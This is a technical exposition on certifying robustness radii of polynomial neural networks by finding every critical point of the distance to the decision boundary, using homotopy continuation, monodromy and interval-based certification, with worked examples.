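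For a network with one hidden layer of squares, B is quadratic, and the equations can miss the nearest boundary point only if B never changes sign. If B has a singular point and we measure coordinates from it, B has no constant or linear terms. So if B is zero at v, it is zero along the whole line through v and the singular point. If the singular point is the nearest boundary point to ξ, the line from it to ξ must be perpendicular to all these lines. When B takes both signs, these lines span the whole space, so ξ must be the singular point itself. This guarantee no longer holds with cubic activations or a second layer of squares.

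### Almost singular boundaries

Adding 10⁻⁶ to the cusp's polynomial gives B = x₂² − x₁³ + 10⁻⁶. Its boundary exists only where x₁ ≥ 0.01, and the nearest point to (−1, 0) is now (0.01, 0), at distance 1.01. The gradient there is (−0.0003, 0), which is nonzero, so the point solves the critical-point equations. Its multiplier is

λ = 1.01 / 0.0003 ≈ 3,367.

In theory the problem has disappeared, but a numerical solver may still have trouble. Some paths in homotopy continuation diverge to infinity, and the solver has to detect and discard them. It could misclassify the path to a finite solution with a very large coordinate as divergent and discard that solution too. Here (0.01, 0) is the only real critical point, so losing it would again produce an infinite margin.

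Subtracting 10⁻⁶ instead moves the nearest point to (−0.01, 0), at distance 0.99. As the added constant falls from 10⁻⁶ through zero to −10⁻⁶, the true margin falls continuously from 1.01 through 1 to 0.99. The margin computed from the equations matches the true margin except when the constant is zero, where the computed margin is infinite. As the constant approaches zero, the nearest point approaches the cusp and its multiplier grows without bound.

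In *On the convergence of critical points on real algebraic sets*, Basu and Mohammad-Nezhad (2025) study such limits in general. They divide a singular set into smooth pieces of different dimensions and look for critical points on each piece separately. If a piece is a single point, such as the cusp, that point counts as critical for every function. They prove that if a critical point of the slightly shifted surface stays bounded as the shift shrinks to zero, its limit is critical on the piece that contains it.

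### Repairs

The most direct fix is to solve a second system, B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) = 0, and add its real solutions to the candidates. For the cusp, the gradient vanishes only at the origin, so this adds one point, at distance 1. A complete list of candidates that includes the singular points always contains the nearest point.

Mathematicians who count critical points, by contrast, exclude singular points. Draisma and colleagues define critical points to be smooth and delete singular points by saturation, an algebraic operation that removes a chosen part of a solution set. *The Euclidean distance degree of one-parameter anchored multiview varieties* (2025) notes that singular sets need this extra step, and Alexandr and colleagues include it in their procedure for computing the ED degree. Saturation is correct for counting, but a certifier that reused the resulting list would miss the cusp. Without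 saturation, the determinant equations keep singular points, because every determinant is zero where the gradient is zero.

A single system can also cover both kinds of candidate if the distance term gets a multiplier of its own:

λ₀(x − ξ) + λ₁∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0, with λ₀ and λ₁ not both zero.

These are the Fritz John conditions for the distance problem. If λ₀ is nonzero, dividing by it gives the critical-point equations with λ = λ₁/λ₀. If λ₀ is zero, ∇B(x) must be zero, so x is a singular point. The solutions are therefore exactly the critical points and the singular points, the same candidates as in the first repair. *Exact relaxation for polynomial optimization on semi-algebraic sets* (2013) gives the same decomposition for a wider class of polynomial problems.

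For problems with inequality constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions are the counterpart of the critical-point equations. *Complexity for exact polynomial optimization strengthened with Fritz John conditions* (2022) points out that these conditions can fail at every local minimum, while the Fritz John conditions hold at all of them. *Exact polynomial optimization strengthened with Fritz John conditions* (2022) attributes the difference to points where the Fritz John conditions hold with λ₀ = 0.

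Since only the ratio of λ₀ to λ₁ matters, the system needs one more equation to fix their scale. *Numerically computing real points on algebraic sets* (Hauenstein, 2011) uses α₀λ₀ + α₁λ₁ = 1 with generic constants α₀ and α₁, which gives n + 2 equations in n + 2 unknowns. This equation also keeps λ₀ and λ₁ moderate in size near a singular point. In the example with λ ≈ 3,367, setting both constants to 1 gives λ₀ ≈ 0.0003 and λ₁ ≈ 0.9997, so a solver should not misclassify the point as a solution at infinity.

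Neither repair is complete if the singular points form a curve or a larger set, because homotopy continuation finds isolated solutions and these are not isolated. A cubic network with one hidden unit and no output biases is an extreme case. Its boundary polynomial is a multiple of (w·x + b)³, whose gradient is zero on the whole boundary. The boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, so the linear formula gives the margin, but the critical-point equations have no solution unless ξ is on the boundary. Replacing the cube with w·x + b solves the problem. In general, one should remove repeated factors from B before setting up the equations.

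For other large singular sets, Hauenstein shifts the polynomial by a generic constant, solves the Fritz John conditions for the shifted surface, and follows the solutions as the shift returns to zero. He uses this to find at least one real point on every connected piece of a set. *Sampling real algebraic varieties for topological data analysis* (2018) applies homotopy continuation to the Fritz John conditions to find nearest points. Under its assumptions, the paths lead to finitely many real points, including a nearest point.

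If a slightly smaller radius is acceptable, the shift does not have to be followed back to zero. Suppose B(ξ) is positive, and choose a small number δ between 0 and B(ξ). On the straight line from ξ to any point where B = 0, B must pass through δ before reaching zero. The nearest point with B = δ is therefore closer than the nearest point with B = 0, and its distance from ξ is a valid certified radius. Hauenstein shows that the shifted surface is smooth for a generic shift, which for a single polynomial means all but finitely many values of δ. For the cusp, δ = 10⁻⁶ gives a radius of 0.99. The shift must bring B(ξ) closer to zero. Adding 10⁻⁶ instead gave a radius of 1.01, which exceeds the margin.

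### Generic weights and trained weights

The same result explains why a network with random weights almost never has a singular boundary. The last layer adds a constant, or bias, to each score, so B includes the difference β between two output biases as an additive constant. With all the other weights fixed, only finitely many values of β make the boundary singular, and a β drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. In the cusp example, any change to either output bias removes the singular point.

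That argument concerns weights drawn at random, but a certificate is for one particular network, whose weights may be special. A designer may leave out the biases or round the weights to a few allowed values. The weights and biases in the cusp network are all small whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly. Alexandr and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty to the training objective that deliberately pushes a quadratic boundary towards a singular one, because singular quadratic boundaries have fewer critical points. In their experiment with two inputs, the boundary moved towards a pair of crossing lines, where the crossing does no harm. But the penalty is also zero for a boundary that has shrunk to a single point, such as x₁² + 4x₂² = 0. The critical-point equations would miss that point unless it was also the test point.

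For some networks the check takes almost no computation. With one hidden layer of h units, Alexandr and colleagues write the boundary polynomial as

B(x) = α₁(w₁·x + b₁)^d + … + α_h(w_h·x + b_h)^d + β,

where w_j and b_j are the weights and bias of hidden unit j, and α_j is the difference between the two weights that the output layer gives it. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors w_j, in which w_j has the coefficient dα_j(w_j·x + b_j)^(d−1). Suppose that d is at least 2, the w_j are linearly independent and no α_j is zero. The gradient then vanishes only where every w_j·x + b_j is zero, and at such a point B equals β. The boundary therefore has a singular point exactly when the two output biases are equal.

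The w_j cannot be independent if there are more hidden units than inputs, as in the cusp network, which has three units and two inputs. One then has to solve the n equations ∇B(x) = 0 in n unknowns and evaluate B at the solutions. These equations are linear if B is quadratic, but higher degrees require a separate polynomial solve. If B is very close to zero at a real solution, the boundary may be almost singular, and a nearby critical point may have a very large multiplier.

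## Finding every critical point

Computing the margin requires finding every real solution of the critical-point equations. Homotopy continuation also finds the non-real solutions, which are discarded afterwards. The extra computation is useful because a method that follows only real solutions can miss the one nearest the input.

### Why the search includes complex solutions

For the parabola x₂ = x₁² and a test point (0, h) on the vertical axis, the critical points of the distance have x₁ = 0 or x₁² = h − 1/2. At h = 0, only (0, 0) is real. At h = 3, the case solved earlier, all three are real, and the two new ones are the nearest to the test point. A solver that followed the one real solution from h = 0 to h = 3 would stay at (0, 0) and miss them. As h decreases from 3, the three real points meet at h = 1/2, and below that only (0, 0) is real.

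For h below 1/2, the other two critical points are complex, with x₁ = ±i√(1/2 − h). The parabola therefore has three distinct critical points over the complex numbers for every h except 1/2, where all three coincide. If h moves from 0 to 3 along a path through complex values that avoids 1/2, the three solutions stay distinct.

Alexandr and colleagues note that for other boundaries too, the number of complex solutions is the same for all generic test points, while the number of real solutions varies. A solver's output can be checked against this constant count. If theory or an earlier run gives 17 solutions, a list of 16 is incomplete. The equations also have real coefficients, so non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, and an unpaired one means that the solver has missed its conjugate.

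### From a solved system to the one of interest

Let F(z) = 0 be the system to solve, where z stands for all the unknowns, here x and λ. Choose a start system G(z) = 0 that has the same number of equations and unknowns and whose solutions are easy to write down. Then blend the two:

H(z, s) = a(1 − s)G(z) + sF(z).

The number a is a random complex constant. At s = 0 the blend has the same solutions as G, and at s = 1 it is F. As s increases from 0 to 1, each solution of G traces a path, and the solver follows all the paths to their ends.

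Alexandr and colleagues illustrate this with one unknown. The target is F = x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8, with roots 2 and 1 ± √3i, and the start system is G = x³ − 1, with roots 1 and −1/2 ± (√3/2)i. With a = 1, the blend is

H(x, s) = x³ − 4sx² + 8sx − 1 − 7s.

Its real root moves from 1 to 2, passing through about 1.42 at the halfway point. The other two roots move from −0.5 ± 0.87i to 1 ± 1.73i, one above the real axis and one below.

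Setting a = 1 works for this cubic but fails for the simpler target x² + 1 with start system x² − 1. The blend then gives x² = 1 − 2s, so the two roots meet at zero when s = 1/2, and a solver can't determine which way each should continue. With a = i, the roots never meet because they stay opposite each other on the unit circle, one moving from 1 to i and the other from −1 to −i.

Dividing the blend by a(1 − s) shows why a random constant is enough. It gives G + uF, where u = s/(a(1 − s)). For a suitable start system, solutions of G + uF collide or escape to infinity at only finitely many complex values of u. As s increases, u moves away from zero along a ray whose direction depends on a, and rays in only finitely many directions hit one of these values. In the quadratic example, those directions are the two real ones. A random complex a avoids them with probability one, although two paths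 may still come close to each other.

### Following one path

A computer can't follow a path continuously, so it takes steps. Because H stays zero along a path, the velocity dz/ds must satisfy

(∂H/∂z)(dz/ds) = −∂H/∂s,

which is known as the Davidenko equation. With several unknowns, ∂H/∂z is a matrix of partial derivatives, and finding the velocity means solving a system of linear equations.

The first step on the cubic's real path, again with a = 1, goes as follows.

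1. **Predict.** At x = 1 and s = 0, ∂H/∂x is 3 and ∂H/∂s is −3, so the velocity is 1. A step of 0.1 in s along the tangent leads to x = 1.1.
2. **Correct.** At x = 1.1 and s = 0.1, H is 0.027 instead of zero, and ∂H/∂x is 3.55. Newton's method subtracts 0.027/3.55 and gives x ≈ 1.0924, where H is about 0.00017. A second correction reduces H to less than 10⁻⁸.

The solver then predicts again from the corrected point.

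Tiny steps waste time, while a large step can leave the prediction so far from the path that Newton's method fails. Path trackers usually shorten the step after a failure and lengthen it after several successes. *Mixed Precision Path Tracking for Polynomial Homotopy Continuation* (2019) instead develops a rule based on how close a prediction has to be for Newton's method to converge and on the distance to the nearest singularity. The method also switches to higher precision where a path is numerically difficult.

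The solver can detect when Newton's method fails to converge. Jumping to another path is a worse error, because it can go undetected. If the prediction lands near a different path, Newton's method may converge to that one instead. Two paths then end at the same solution, and the solver may miss another solution. *A Robust Numerical Path Tracking Algorithm for Polynomial Homotopy Continuation* (2019) describes a tracker that reduces this risk by estimating the distance to the nearest other path before each step. Certified trackers rule out such jumps but need more computation.

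Solvers missed solutions in an early benchmark. In *HomotopyContinuation.jl*, Breiding and Timme (2017) introduced the software package on which Alexandr and colleagues build their certifier. They ran it and two older packages ten times on each of four systems, with default settings. On a system with 924 solutions, their package found all of them in every run, in about 8 seconds. PHCpack never found them all and averaged 918.4. Bertini found them all in eight of ten runs. With adaptive precision, Bertini found them all every time but took 1,028 seconds instead of 49. All three versions are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current software. They do show that a run can end normally with a few solutions missing, and any one of those could be the nearest boundary point.

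### Paths that go to infinity

The start system often has more solutions than the target system, so the extra paths have no solution to converge to. Their coordinates typically grow without bound as s approaches 1.

The parabola is a small example. Its critical-point equations are

- x₁ − ξ₁ − 2λx₁ = 0
- x₂ − ξ₂ + λ = 0
- x₂ − x₁² = 0

and they have degrees 2, 1 and 2. A start system with the same degrees has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 solutions, but the parabola has three critical points, so one of the four paths diverges.

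Near s = 1, solvers switch to procedures called endgames, which estimate where a path ends without stepping all the way to a difficult endpoint. Endgames also handle paths that merge at the end, as three do if the test point is (0, 1/2). Breiding and Timme compute in projective coordinates to keep the numbers moderate. These coordinates represent a point by ratios, so even a point at infinity has finite coordinates. A critical point with a very large multiplier can still be hard to tell from a point at infinity.

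### Starting from degrees or from monomials

The simplest start system uses only the degrees of the equations. If the degrees are d₁, d₂ and so on, the start equations are z₁^d₁ = 1, z₂^d₂ = 1 and so on, as with x³ − 1 above. These are easy to solve, but the number of solutions is the product of the degrees, called the Bézout bound, which can be far larger than the number of critical points. A cubic boundary with 8 inputs gives nine equations of degree 3, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 paths, although a generic test point has at most 765 critical points.

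A polyhedral start system takes account of which monomials appear in each equation. Each monomial's exponents can be plotted as a point, and the smallest convex shape containing an equation's points is its Newton polytope. The mixed volume, a number computed from the polytopes of all the equations, is an upper bound on the number of isolated solutions with no zero coordinate. For the parabola and a test point off its axis, the mixed volume is 3, and each of the three paths leads to a solution.

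Huber and Sturmfels turned this bound into an algorithm, which *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) credits with catalysing the field. The algorithm divides the sum of the polytopes into cells. Some cells each yield a system of two-term equations, which is easy to solve. The solver follows the solutions of these systems to those of a system with random coefficients and the same monomials as the target, and then to those of the target.

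Three of Breiding and Timme's test systems show how much the bounds can differ:

| System | Bézout bound | Mixed volume | Complex solutions | Real solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of a six-joint robot arm | 1,024 | 288 | 16 | 0 |
| Locating two electric dipoles in the heart | 576 | 121 | 4 | 2 |
| A problem in magnetism | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 326 |

Monomials help a great deal with the first two but not with the third. Even for the robot arm, 272 of the 288 polyhedral paths lead to no new solution, because the coefficients of a real problem are not random.

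The mixed volume also takes time to compute. *Homotopy Iterators* (Breiding, Brysiewicz and Friedman, 2025) describes a system of 10 equations for which the polyhedral start reduces the number of paths from about 25 billion to 9.9 million. Computing the mixed volume took about 45 minutes, and the solver could not follow any paths until that was done. HomotopyContinuation.jl nevertheless uses polyhedral starts by default now, although its first version used total degree.

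### Starting from one solution

Monodromy needs neither bound. It starts with one solution of a system with adjustable parameters, moves the parameters around a closed loop, and follows the solution as they move. When the parameters return to their original values, the path may end at a different solution of the original system.

On the parabola, let h start at 3/2, where two of the critical points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and go once around 1/2 on a circle in the complex plane. Since x₁² = h − 1/2, x₁ makes only half a turn around 0 and changes sign, so following (1, 1) leads to (−1, 1). The third critical point, (0, 0), stays fixed as h varies. To reach it from the other two, we must also vary the test point's first coordinate.

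If each loop took one known solution to a random solution, finding all 17 solutions of a system would take about 58 loops on average, because many loops would end at solutions already found. Duff, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy*, use a much more efficient method that follows all known solutions together and reuses routes between a few fixed systems. They show that if each new loop shuffles the solutions uniformly at random, about two loops are enough on average to connect them all. The expected number of paths then grows only in proportion to the number of solutions.

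Path failures also do less damage than in the other methods, because a solution missed on one path may be found on another. *Monodromy Solver* (2018) reports that the approach still works when many paths fail.

Monodromy is most useful when a system has far fewer solutions than the Bézout bound, as *96120* (2019) notes. One test case is the classical problem of finding the 3,264 conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, including complex ones) that touch five given conics. Breiding and colleagues solved it on a laptop in about 60 seconds with monodromy, 140 seconds with a polyhedral start, which required 27,072 paths, and 450 seconds with a total-degree start.

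### The seed for attention modules

Alexandr and colleagues used monodromy for lightning self-attention, a polynomial version of the attention mechanism in language models. Its scores are cubic in the input, but its decision boundaries have far fewer critical points than a generic cubic. For one module with 4 inputs, for example, there are 17 instead of 45. They warn that if the solver follows the generic number of paths instead, most of the paths diverge, and the resulting numerical instability causes it to drop valid solutions.

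To get a first solution, they choose the answer before the problem:

1. Pick a random complex point x₀, a random multiplier λ₀ and random weights.
2. Adjust an output bias, which adds a constant to B, so that B(x₀) = 0.
3. Set the test point to ξ₀ = x₀ + λ₀∇B(x₀).

The critical-point equations then hold at x₀ by construction. For example, using real numbers for simplicity, let B = x₂ − x₁² + β, x₀ = (1, 2) and λ₀ = 1. Then B(x₀) = 0 requires β = −1. The gradient at x₀ is (−2, 1), so ξ₀ = (−1, 3), and x₀ − ξ₀ + λ₀∇B(x₀) = (2, −1) + (−2, 1) = (0, 0).

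From this seed, the solver moves the weights, biases and test point together around loops. By default, it stops when further loops find no new critical points. Alexandr and colleagues report that in practice the number found settles at the ED degree of the architecture.

This stopping rule is a heuristic. Suppose a solver has found 16 of 17 solutions. If each loop shuffled all 17 uniformly at random, a loop would miss the last one with probability 1/17, and five loops in a row would miss it about once in 1.4 million tries. But real loops need not shuffle uniformly. For example, a loop that doesn't go around any collision takes every solution back to itself. Duff and colleagues assume uniform shuffling for their analysis and say that the true distribution is too hard to analyse.

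A solver may also be unable to reach some solutions. If the boundary consists of the lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and ξ is the origin, the critical points are (1, 0) and (0, 2). As the test point moves, each critical point stays on its own line. A solver that started from (0, 2) and moved only the test point would therefore never find (1, 0), and it would report a margin of 2 instead of 1. Moving the weights as well can help, because the lines may then deform into a single curve.

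Duff and colleagues state that loops can connect all the solutions if and only if the set of all pairs of parameters and solutions is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into separate algebraic pieces. Even with a proof of this, we don't know when to stop searching. *Numerical Elimination* (2026) proves irreducibility for its own system but still uses a heuristic to end the search. A count from monodromy is therefore strong evidence of the total number of solutions, but strictly it is only a lower bound.

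### Reusing the solutions for new test points

Certifying many inputs for the same network does not require starting from scratch each time, because only ξ changes in the equations. One solves the system once for a generic complex test point u, by any of the methods above, and keeps the solutions. For each real test point ξ, one then moves the test point along the segment

(1 − s)u + sξ

and follows the stored solutions from s = 0 to s = 1. This is a parameter homotopy. It follows exactly as many paths as the ED degree, and unless ξ is exceptional, none of them diverges or merges with another.

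This works because the number of isolated simple solutions is the same for all parameters outside an exceptional set defined by polynomial equations, a result Breiding and colleagues cite as the parameter continuation theorem. A generic complex u plays the same role as the random constant a. For the parabola, moving h in a straight line from 0 to 3 passes through the collision at 1/2, but moving it in a straight line from i to 3 avoids the collision because h stays non-real until the end.

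Alexandr and colleagues used a parameter homotopy to map how many real critical points different test points have, for the module with 17 complex critical points. For one map, they sampled 15,000 test points in a plane and followed 17 paths to each, or 255,000 in total. Total-degree starts would have needed 3⁵ = 243 paths per test point, about 3.6 million in total. Alexandr and colleagues describe their starting point as real, but a complex one is safer, because some solutions have to collide or escape to infinity along a straight segment between real test points with different numbers of real solutions.

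The first solve can take much longer than later ones. For the problem of the 3,264 conics, *3264 Conics in a Second* (2019) describes the first solve as requiring significantly more computation than following the stored solutions to new conics, but it has to be done only once. If the parameters also include the weights, the stored solutions can be used for other networks with the same architecture.

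The paths are independent, so a computer can follow them on separate processors. It also doesn't have to store all the endpoints. Breiding and colleagues added a mode to HomotopyContinuation.jl that produces solutions one at a time, and a certifier could use it to keep only the nearest real solution so far. The certifier could reject a proposed radius as soon as it found a real solution closer than that, but it would have to follow every path before accepting the radius.

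### Elimination to a single polynomial

An older approach uses exact algebra instead of numerical paths. It adds the squared distance t = ‖x − ξ‖² as an unknown in the critical-point equations, then eliminates x and λ to leave a single polynomial in t. Ottaviani and Sodomaco (2018) call this the ED polynomial and study it in *The Distance Function from a Real Algebraic Variety*. For a generic test point, its roots are the squared distances from ξ to the critical points, and its degree is the ED degree.

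For the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 and ξ = (1/2, 0), the polynomial is

(t − 9/4)(t − 25/4)(t − 11/12)²,

up to a constant factor. The roots are the squares of the distances found by hand. The last factor is squared because the two nearest points are mirror images and have the same distance. Ottaviani and Sodomaco show that a test point on an axis of symmetry always produces such a repeated root.

For conics there is a shortcut, which they take from the nineteenth-century geometer George Salmon. A circle around ξ with squared radius t touches the ellipse exactly when t is the squared distance to a critical point. Write the equations of the ellipse and the circle as symmetric 3 × 3 matrices A and C. When the curves touch, the determinant of A + μC, a cubic polynomial in μ, has a repeated root. In this example the determinant is

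−(μ + 4)(tμ² + (t + 15/4)μ + 4).

The quadratic factor has a repeated root when (t + 15/4)² = 16t, which gives t = 9/4 and t = 25/4. The cubic's only other possible repeated root is μ = −4, which is also a root of the quadratic factor when 12t − 11 = 0, so t = 11/12. The discriminant of the cubic, which is zero when two of its roots coincide, is 144 times the distance polynomial above, including the squared factor.

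The smallest positive root is not always the squared margin, because a real value of t can come from complex critical points. For the parabola and ξ = (0, 0.3), the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), where t = 0.09. The two complex critical points have x₁² = x₂ = −0.2, which gives t = −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05. Taking the smallest root would therefore give a radius of about 0.22 instead of 0.3. If the nearest boundary point is smooth, the smallest positive root never overestimates the radius, because the true squared margin is also one of the roots.

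When the weights and test point are rational, elimination requires no rounding and tracks no paths that could be lost. If the coordinates of ξ are left as symbols, a single polynomial covers every test point. But elimination combines polynomials to cancel their leading terms, and each combination can have more terms and longer coefficients than the ones before it. The intermediate polynomials can therefore be far larger than the final one, and symbolic coordinates for ξ make them larger still.

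Ottaviani and Sodomaco perform the elimination for a conic with symbolic coefficients in only a few lines of code in the algebra system Macaulay2. For the attention modules, Alexandr and colleagues found a related elimination infeasible when computing the ED discriminant, the set of test points at which two critical points merge, so they used homotopy continuation, even for the module with only four inputs.

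## Selecting the nearest real solution and proving the radius

For each rival class, homotopy continuation returns a list of complex solutions. The nearest real solution is easy to pick from this list, but it is harder to prove that no closer one exists, because the solver may have missed a solution or misjudged whether one is real.

### From the list to a decision

Algorithm 1 of Alexandr and colleagues takes a network, a test point ξ and a proposed radius ε. It starts with an infinite margin and takes the rival classes one at a time. For each rival it

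1. solves the critical-point equations,
2. discards every solution whose imaginary part exceeds a tolerance, and
3. computes the distance from ξ to each remaining solution, lowering the margin if one of them is closer than anything found so far.

After checking the last rival class, the algorithm certifies ε if the margin is greater than ε. If the two are equal, it does not certify ε, although the open ball of radius ε is safe.

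The solver needs a tolerance because it works with rounded complex numbers, so a real solution may come out as 0.4 + 10⁻¹⁷i. Alexandr and colleagues give no value for the tolerance. Their solver, HomotopyContinuation.jl, by default treats a solution as real if no coordinate, including the multiplier λ, has an imaginary part above 10⁻⁶.

### The margin at (−2, 0)

The small quadratic network introduced earlier has the boundary polynomial

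B(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1.

At ξ = (−2, 0) its scores are 35 and 55, so it predicts the second class. The critical-point equations are

- x₁ + 2 − λ(16x₁ + 2x₂ + 6) = 0
- x₂ − λ(2x₁ − 6x₂ + 2) = 0
- B(x) = 0

For a fixed λ, the first two equations are linear in x. Solving them and substituting the result into the last one leaves

(5λ + 1)²(20λ² − 4λ − 1) = 0.

All the roots are real, and −1/5 is a double root.

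| Solution | λ | Distance from ξ | Distance compared with nearby boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.832, −0.374) | −0.145 | 1.226 | smallest |
| (−0.8, 0.4), double | −0.2 | 1.265 | neither smallest nor largest |
| (−0.048, 0.214) | 0.345 | 1.964 | smallest |

The margin is √(2.68 − 0.48√6), or 1.22648 to five decimals. A certified radius has to be rounded down, so 1.2264 is valid but 1.2265 is too large.

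The boundary is a hyperbola, and the two closer solutions lie on the same branch. A local search moving down this branch gets steadily closer to ξ until it reaches (−0.8, 0.4), where the distance levels off before falling again. A search that stops when the distance stops changing could end there and return 1.265. On the other branch, it would return 1.964.

Either answer would lead to a false certificate for ε = 1.25. At (−0.82, −0.378), which is 1.239 from ξ, the scores are 10.35 and 10.24, so the network predicts the first class.

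### Errors that matter and errors that don't

That one input disproves ε = 1.25, whether it came from a solver or a guess, and checking it takes a few multiplications.

A certificate is a claim about every point in the ball, so a solution that the solver misses can make it false. If the solver lost the path to (−0.832, −0.374), Algorithm 1 would return 1.265 and certify 1.25. The singular points that the critical-point equations miss have the same effect. Counting a non-real solution as real can only lower the radius, so that error can make the certificate too conservative but not false.

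Discarding a real solution as complex is therefore the dangerous mistake, and a fixed tolerance makes it possible. An example is the cusp with 10⁻¹⁸ added, B = x₂² − x₁³ + 10⁻¹⁸, and ξ = (−1, 0). The only real critical point is (10⁻⁶, 0), and its multiplier is about 3.3 × 10¹¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so the computed multiplier could easily be off by 10⁻⁵ or more. If the error has an imaginary part of that size, it exceeds the default tolerance, and the algorithm discards the solution and returns an infinite margin.

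### Enclosing a solution

A rigorous method must produce a region and prove that it contains exactly one solution. A small value of B or of the equations does not prove that a solution is nearby. For example, the polynomial x² + 10⁻¹⁴ equals 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 0 but has no real root.

Smale's alpha theory can prove that a true solution lies near an approximate one, using the behaviour of Newton's method at that single point. It multiplies the length of the next Newton step by a number that measures how strongly the equations curve. The product is called α. *The NumericalCertification package in Macaulay2* (2022) gives a threshold of (13 − 3√17)/4, or about 0.158, for α. If α is below this threshold, Newton's method converges quadratically from the point to a true solution, which is at most twice the step length away from the point.

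In the example, the second coordinate of the nearest point is a root of f(t) = 25t² + 4t − 2. At t = −0.375, f is 0.015625 and its derivative is −14.75, so the Newton step has length 0.00106. For a quadratic, the curvature factor is |f″/(2f′)|, which here is 25/14.75 ≈ 1.69. The product of the step length and the curvature factor is about 0.0018, far below the threshold, so f has a root within 0.0022 of −0.375.

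Interval methods replace numbers with intervals. Each operation returns an interval that contains every possible result, with its ends rounded outward, so rounding cannot make the answer false. For one unknown, the Krawczyk test takes an interval I, a point t₀ in it and an approximate derivative m, and computes

K(I) = t₀ − f(t₀)/m + (1 − f′(I)/m)(I − t₀).

If K(I) lies inside I, then I contains a root. If the factor 1 − f′(I)/m is also smaller than 1 in absolute value throughout, the root is unique. Complex intervals need a stricter limit of 1/√2. With several unknowns, division by m becomes multiplication by an approximate inverse of the matrix of partial derivatives.

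Take I = [−0.38, −0.37], t₀ = −0.375 and m = −14.75. The derivative ranges over [−15, −14.5], so the factor is at most 0.017 in absolute value, and K(I) lies within [−0.37403, −0.37385]. This range is inside I, which proves that I contains exactly one root and that the root lies in the narrower range.

The way a polynomial is written affects how tight its interval bounds are. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, give the example of (x + y)z with x in [−1, 0], y = 1 and z in [0, 1]. Evaluating this form gives [0, 1], but evaluating xz + yz gives [−1, 1]. Their software therefore rewrites polynomials to use fewer operations, and switches to higher precision if 64-bit arithmetic is not enough.

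They built the test into HomotopyContinuation.jl as the function `certify`. It takes the solver's approximate solutions and tries to return a box around each true solution. If it fails, a true solution may still exist. For one instance of the 3,264 conics problem, it proved in under three seconds that all the conics were real and distinct. Hauenstein and Sottile's earlier program *alphaCertified* (2010), which applies alpha theory, had taken more than 36 hours on the same problem because it used exact fractions.

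### Real, not real or undecided

The boxes also replace the tolerance, because non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs. Suppose a box contains exactly one solution, and also contains the conjugate of every point of K(I). Then the solution's conjugate, which is also a solution, is in the box, so the two must be equal and the solution is real. If the box's range of imaginary parts for some coordinate excludes zero, the solution is not real.

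If a box fails both tests, the software can raise the precision. A certifier can also treat the undecided solution as real, since this can only make the radius smaller.

Each remaining box gives an interval of possible distances from ξ. Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock (2020), in *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume*, note that if one interval lies entirely below the others, its box must contain the nearest point. A certified radius does not require this separation, because the smallest lower end among the intervals is a valid radius. This works even on the ellipse solved earlier, where two mirror-image points are equally near and no precision could separate their intervals.

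The Krawczyk test cannot certify double solutions. In the example, the second coordinate of (−0.8, 0.4) is a root of (5t − 2)², whose derivative is zero at the root. The factor 1 − f′(I)/m therefore includes 1 for any interval I around the root, and the test fails at every precision. The same happens in several unknowns, so `certify` covers only nonsingular solutions, where the matrix of partial derivatives is invertible. *The NumericalCertification package in Macaulay2* describes deflation, which enlarges the system so that a multiple solution becomes a nonsingular one.

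### Completeness by counting

Certified boxes that do not overlap contain different solutions, so the number of such boxes is a lower bound on the number of solutions. If it equals a theoretical upper bound, the list of solutions is complete.

Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock propose this for nearest-point problems. Their upper bound is the mixed volume of the critical-point equations. They prove that if the boundary polynomial has a constant term, the ED degree is at most this mixed volume, with equality for generic coefficients. The example's B has no constant term, but moving the origin gives it one without changing any distance.

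An upper bound on the number of solutions is essential for proving that a list of them is complete. For a problem about designing mechanical linkages, an earlier numerical computation had found 92,736 solutions. Breiding, Rose and Timme found 92,752 and certified them as distinct in 38 seconds. This proves that the earlier list was missing at least 16 solutions, but not that their own list is complete. The list of 3,264 conics is complete because geometers had already proved that there are at most that many.

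This argument fails at ξ = (−2, 0) because of the double solution. A conic has at most four isolated critical points, but here there are only three distinct ones, and `certify` can certify only two of them. One fix is to use a nearby test point instead. At (−2.001, 0), the double solution splits into two real ones about 0.03 apart, so there are four separate solutions to certify and the count matches the bound. The margin there is about 1.2274. The ball of radius 1.2274 − 0.001 = 1.2264 around (−2, 0) lies inside the ball around the new point, so 1.2264 is a certified radius for the original point.

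Macaulay2's *msolveRealSolutions* is another option, and it avoids counting. It uses symbolic methods to compute all the real solutions of a system with rational coefficients and finitely many complex solutions, and it can return exact rational intervals around each real solution. Weights stored in floating point are rational numbers, so the method can in principle handle trained networks, but large systems are limited by the growth of intermediate polynomials described for elimination.

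Counting also fails when the best proved bound is higher than the true number of critical points. For the attention module with four inputs, monodromy finds 17 critical points, while the bound for a generic cubic is 45. Certifying all 17 would leave up to 28 others unaccounted for. The 17 cannot serve as the upper bound, because a monodromy count is only a lower bound. The mixed volume might be lower than 45, but it would have to be exactly 17 for the argument to work.

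### Completeness by certified tracking

The other approach is to prove that the solver followed each path correctly. Duff and Lee (2024), in *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method*, draw a box around the current solution, choose a short interval of the homotopy parameter s, and apply the Krawczyk test to all values in that interval at once. If the test succeeds, the box contains exactly one solution for each of those values, so the tracker cannot have jumped to another path. The tracker then recentres the box and tries a larger one with a longer step. If the test fails, it shrinks both.

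A fast-moving solution soon leaves a fixed box, so their improved version moves the box along a predicted line. Guillemot and Lairez (2024), in *Validated Numerics for Algebraic Path Tracking*, use a curved prediction and account for the rounding in real interval software. Their program, algpath, uses a contraction factor, which is small when a box passes the test easily. According to *Belyi map verification using certified path tracking* (2026), the program refines the box until the factor is at most 1/8, then advances s as far as it can prove that the factor stays at or below 7/8.

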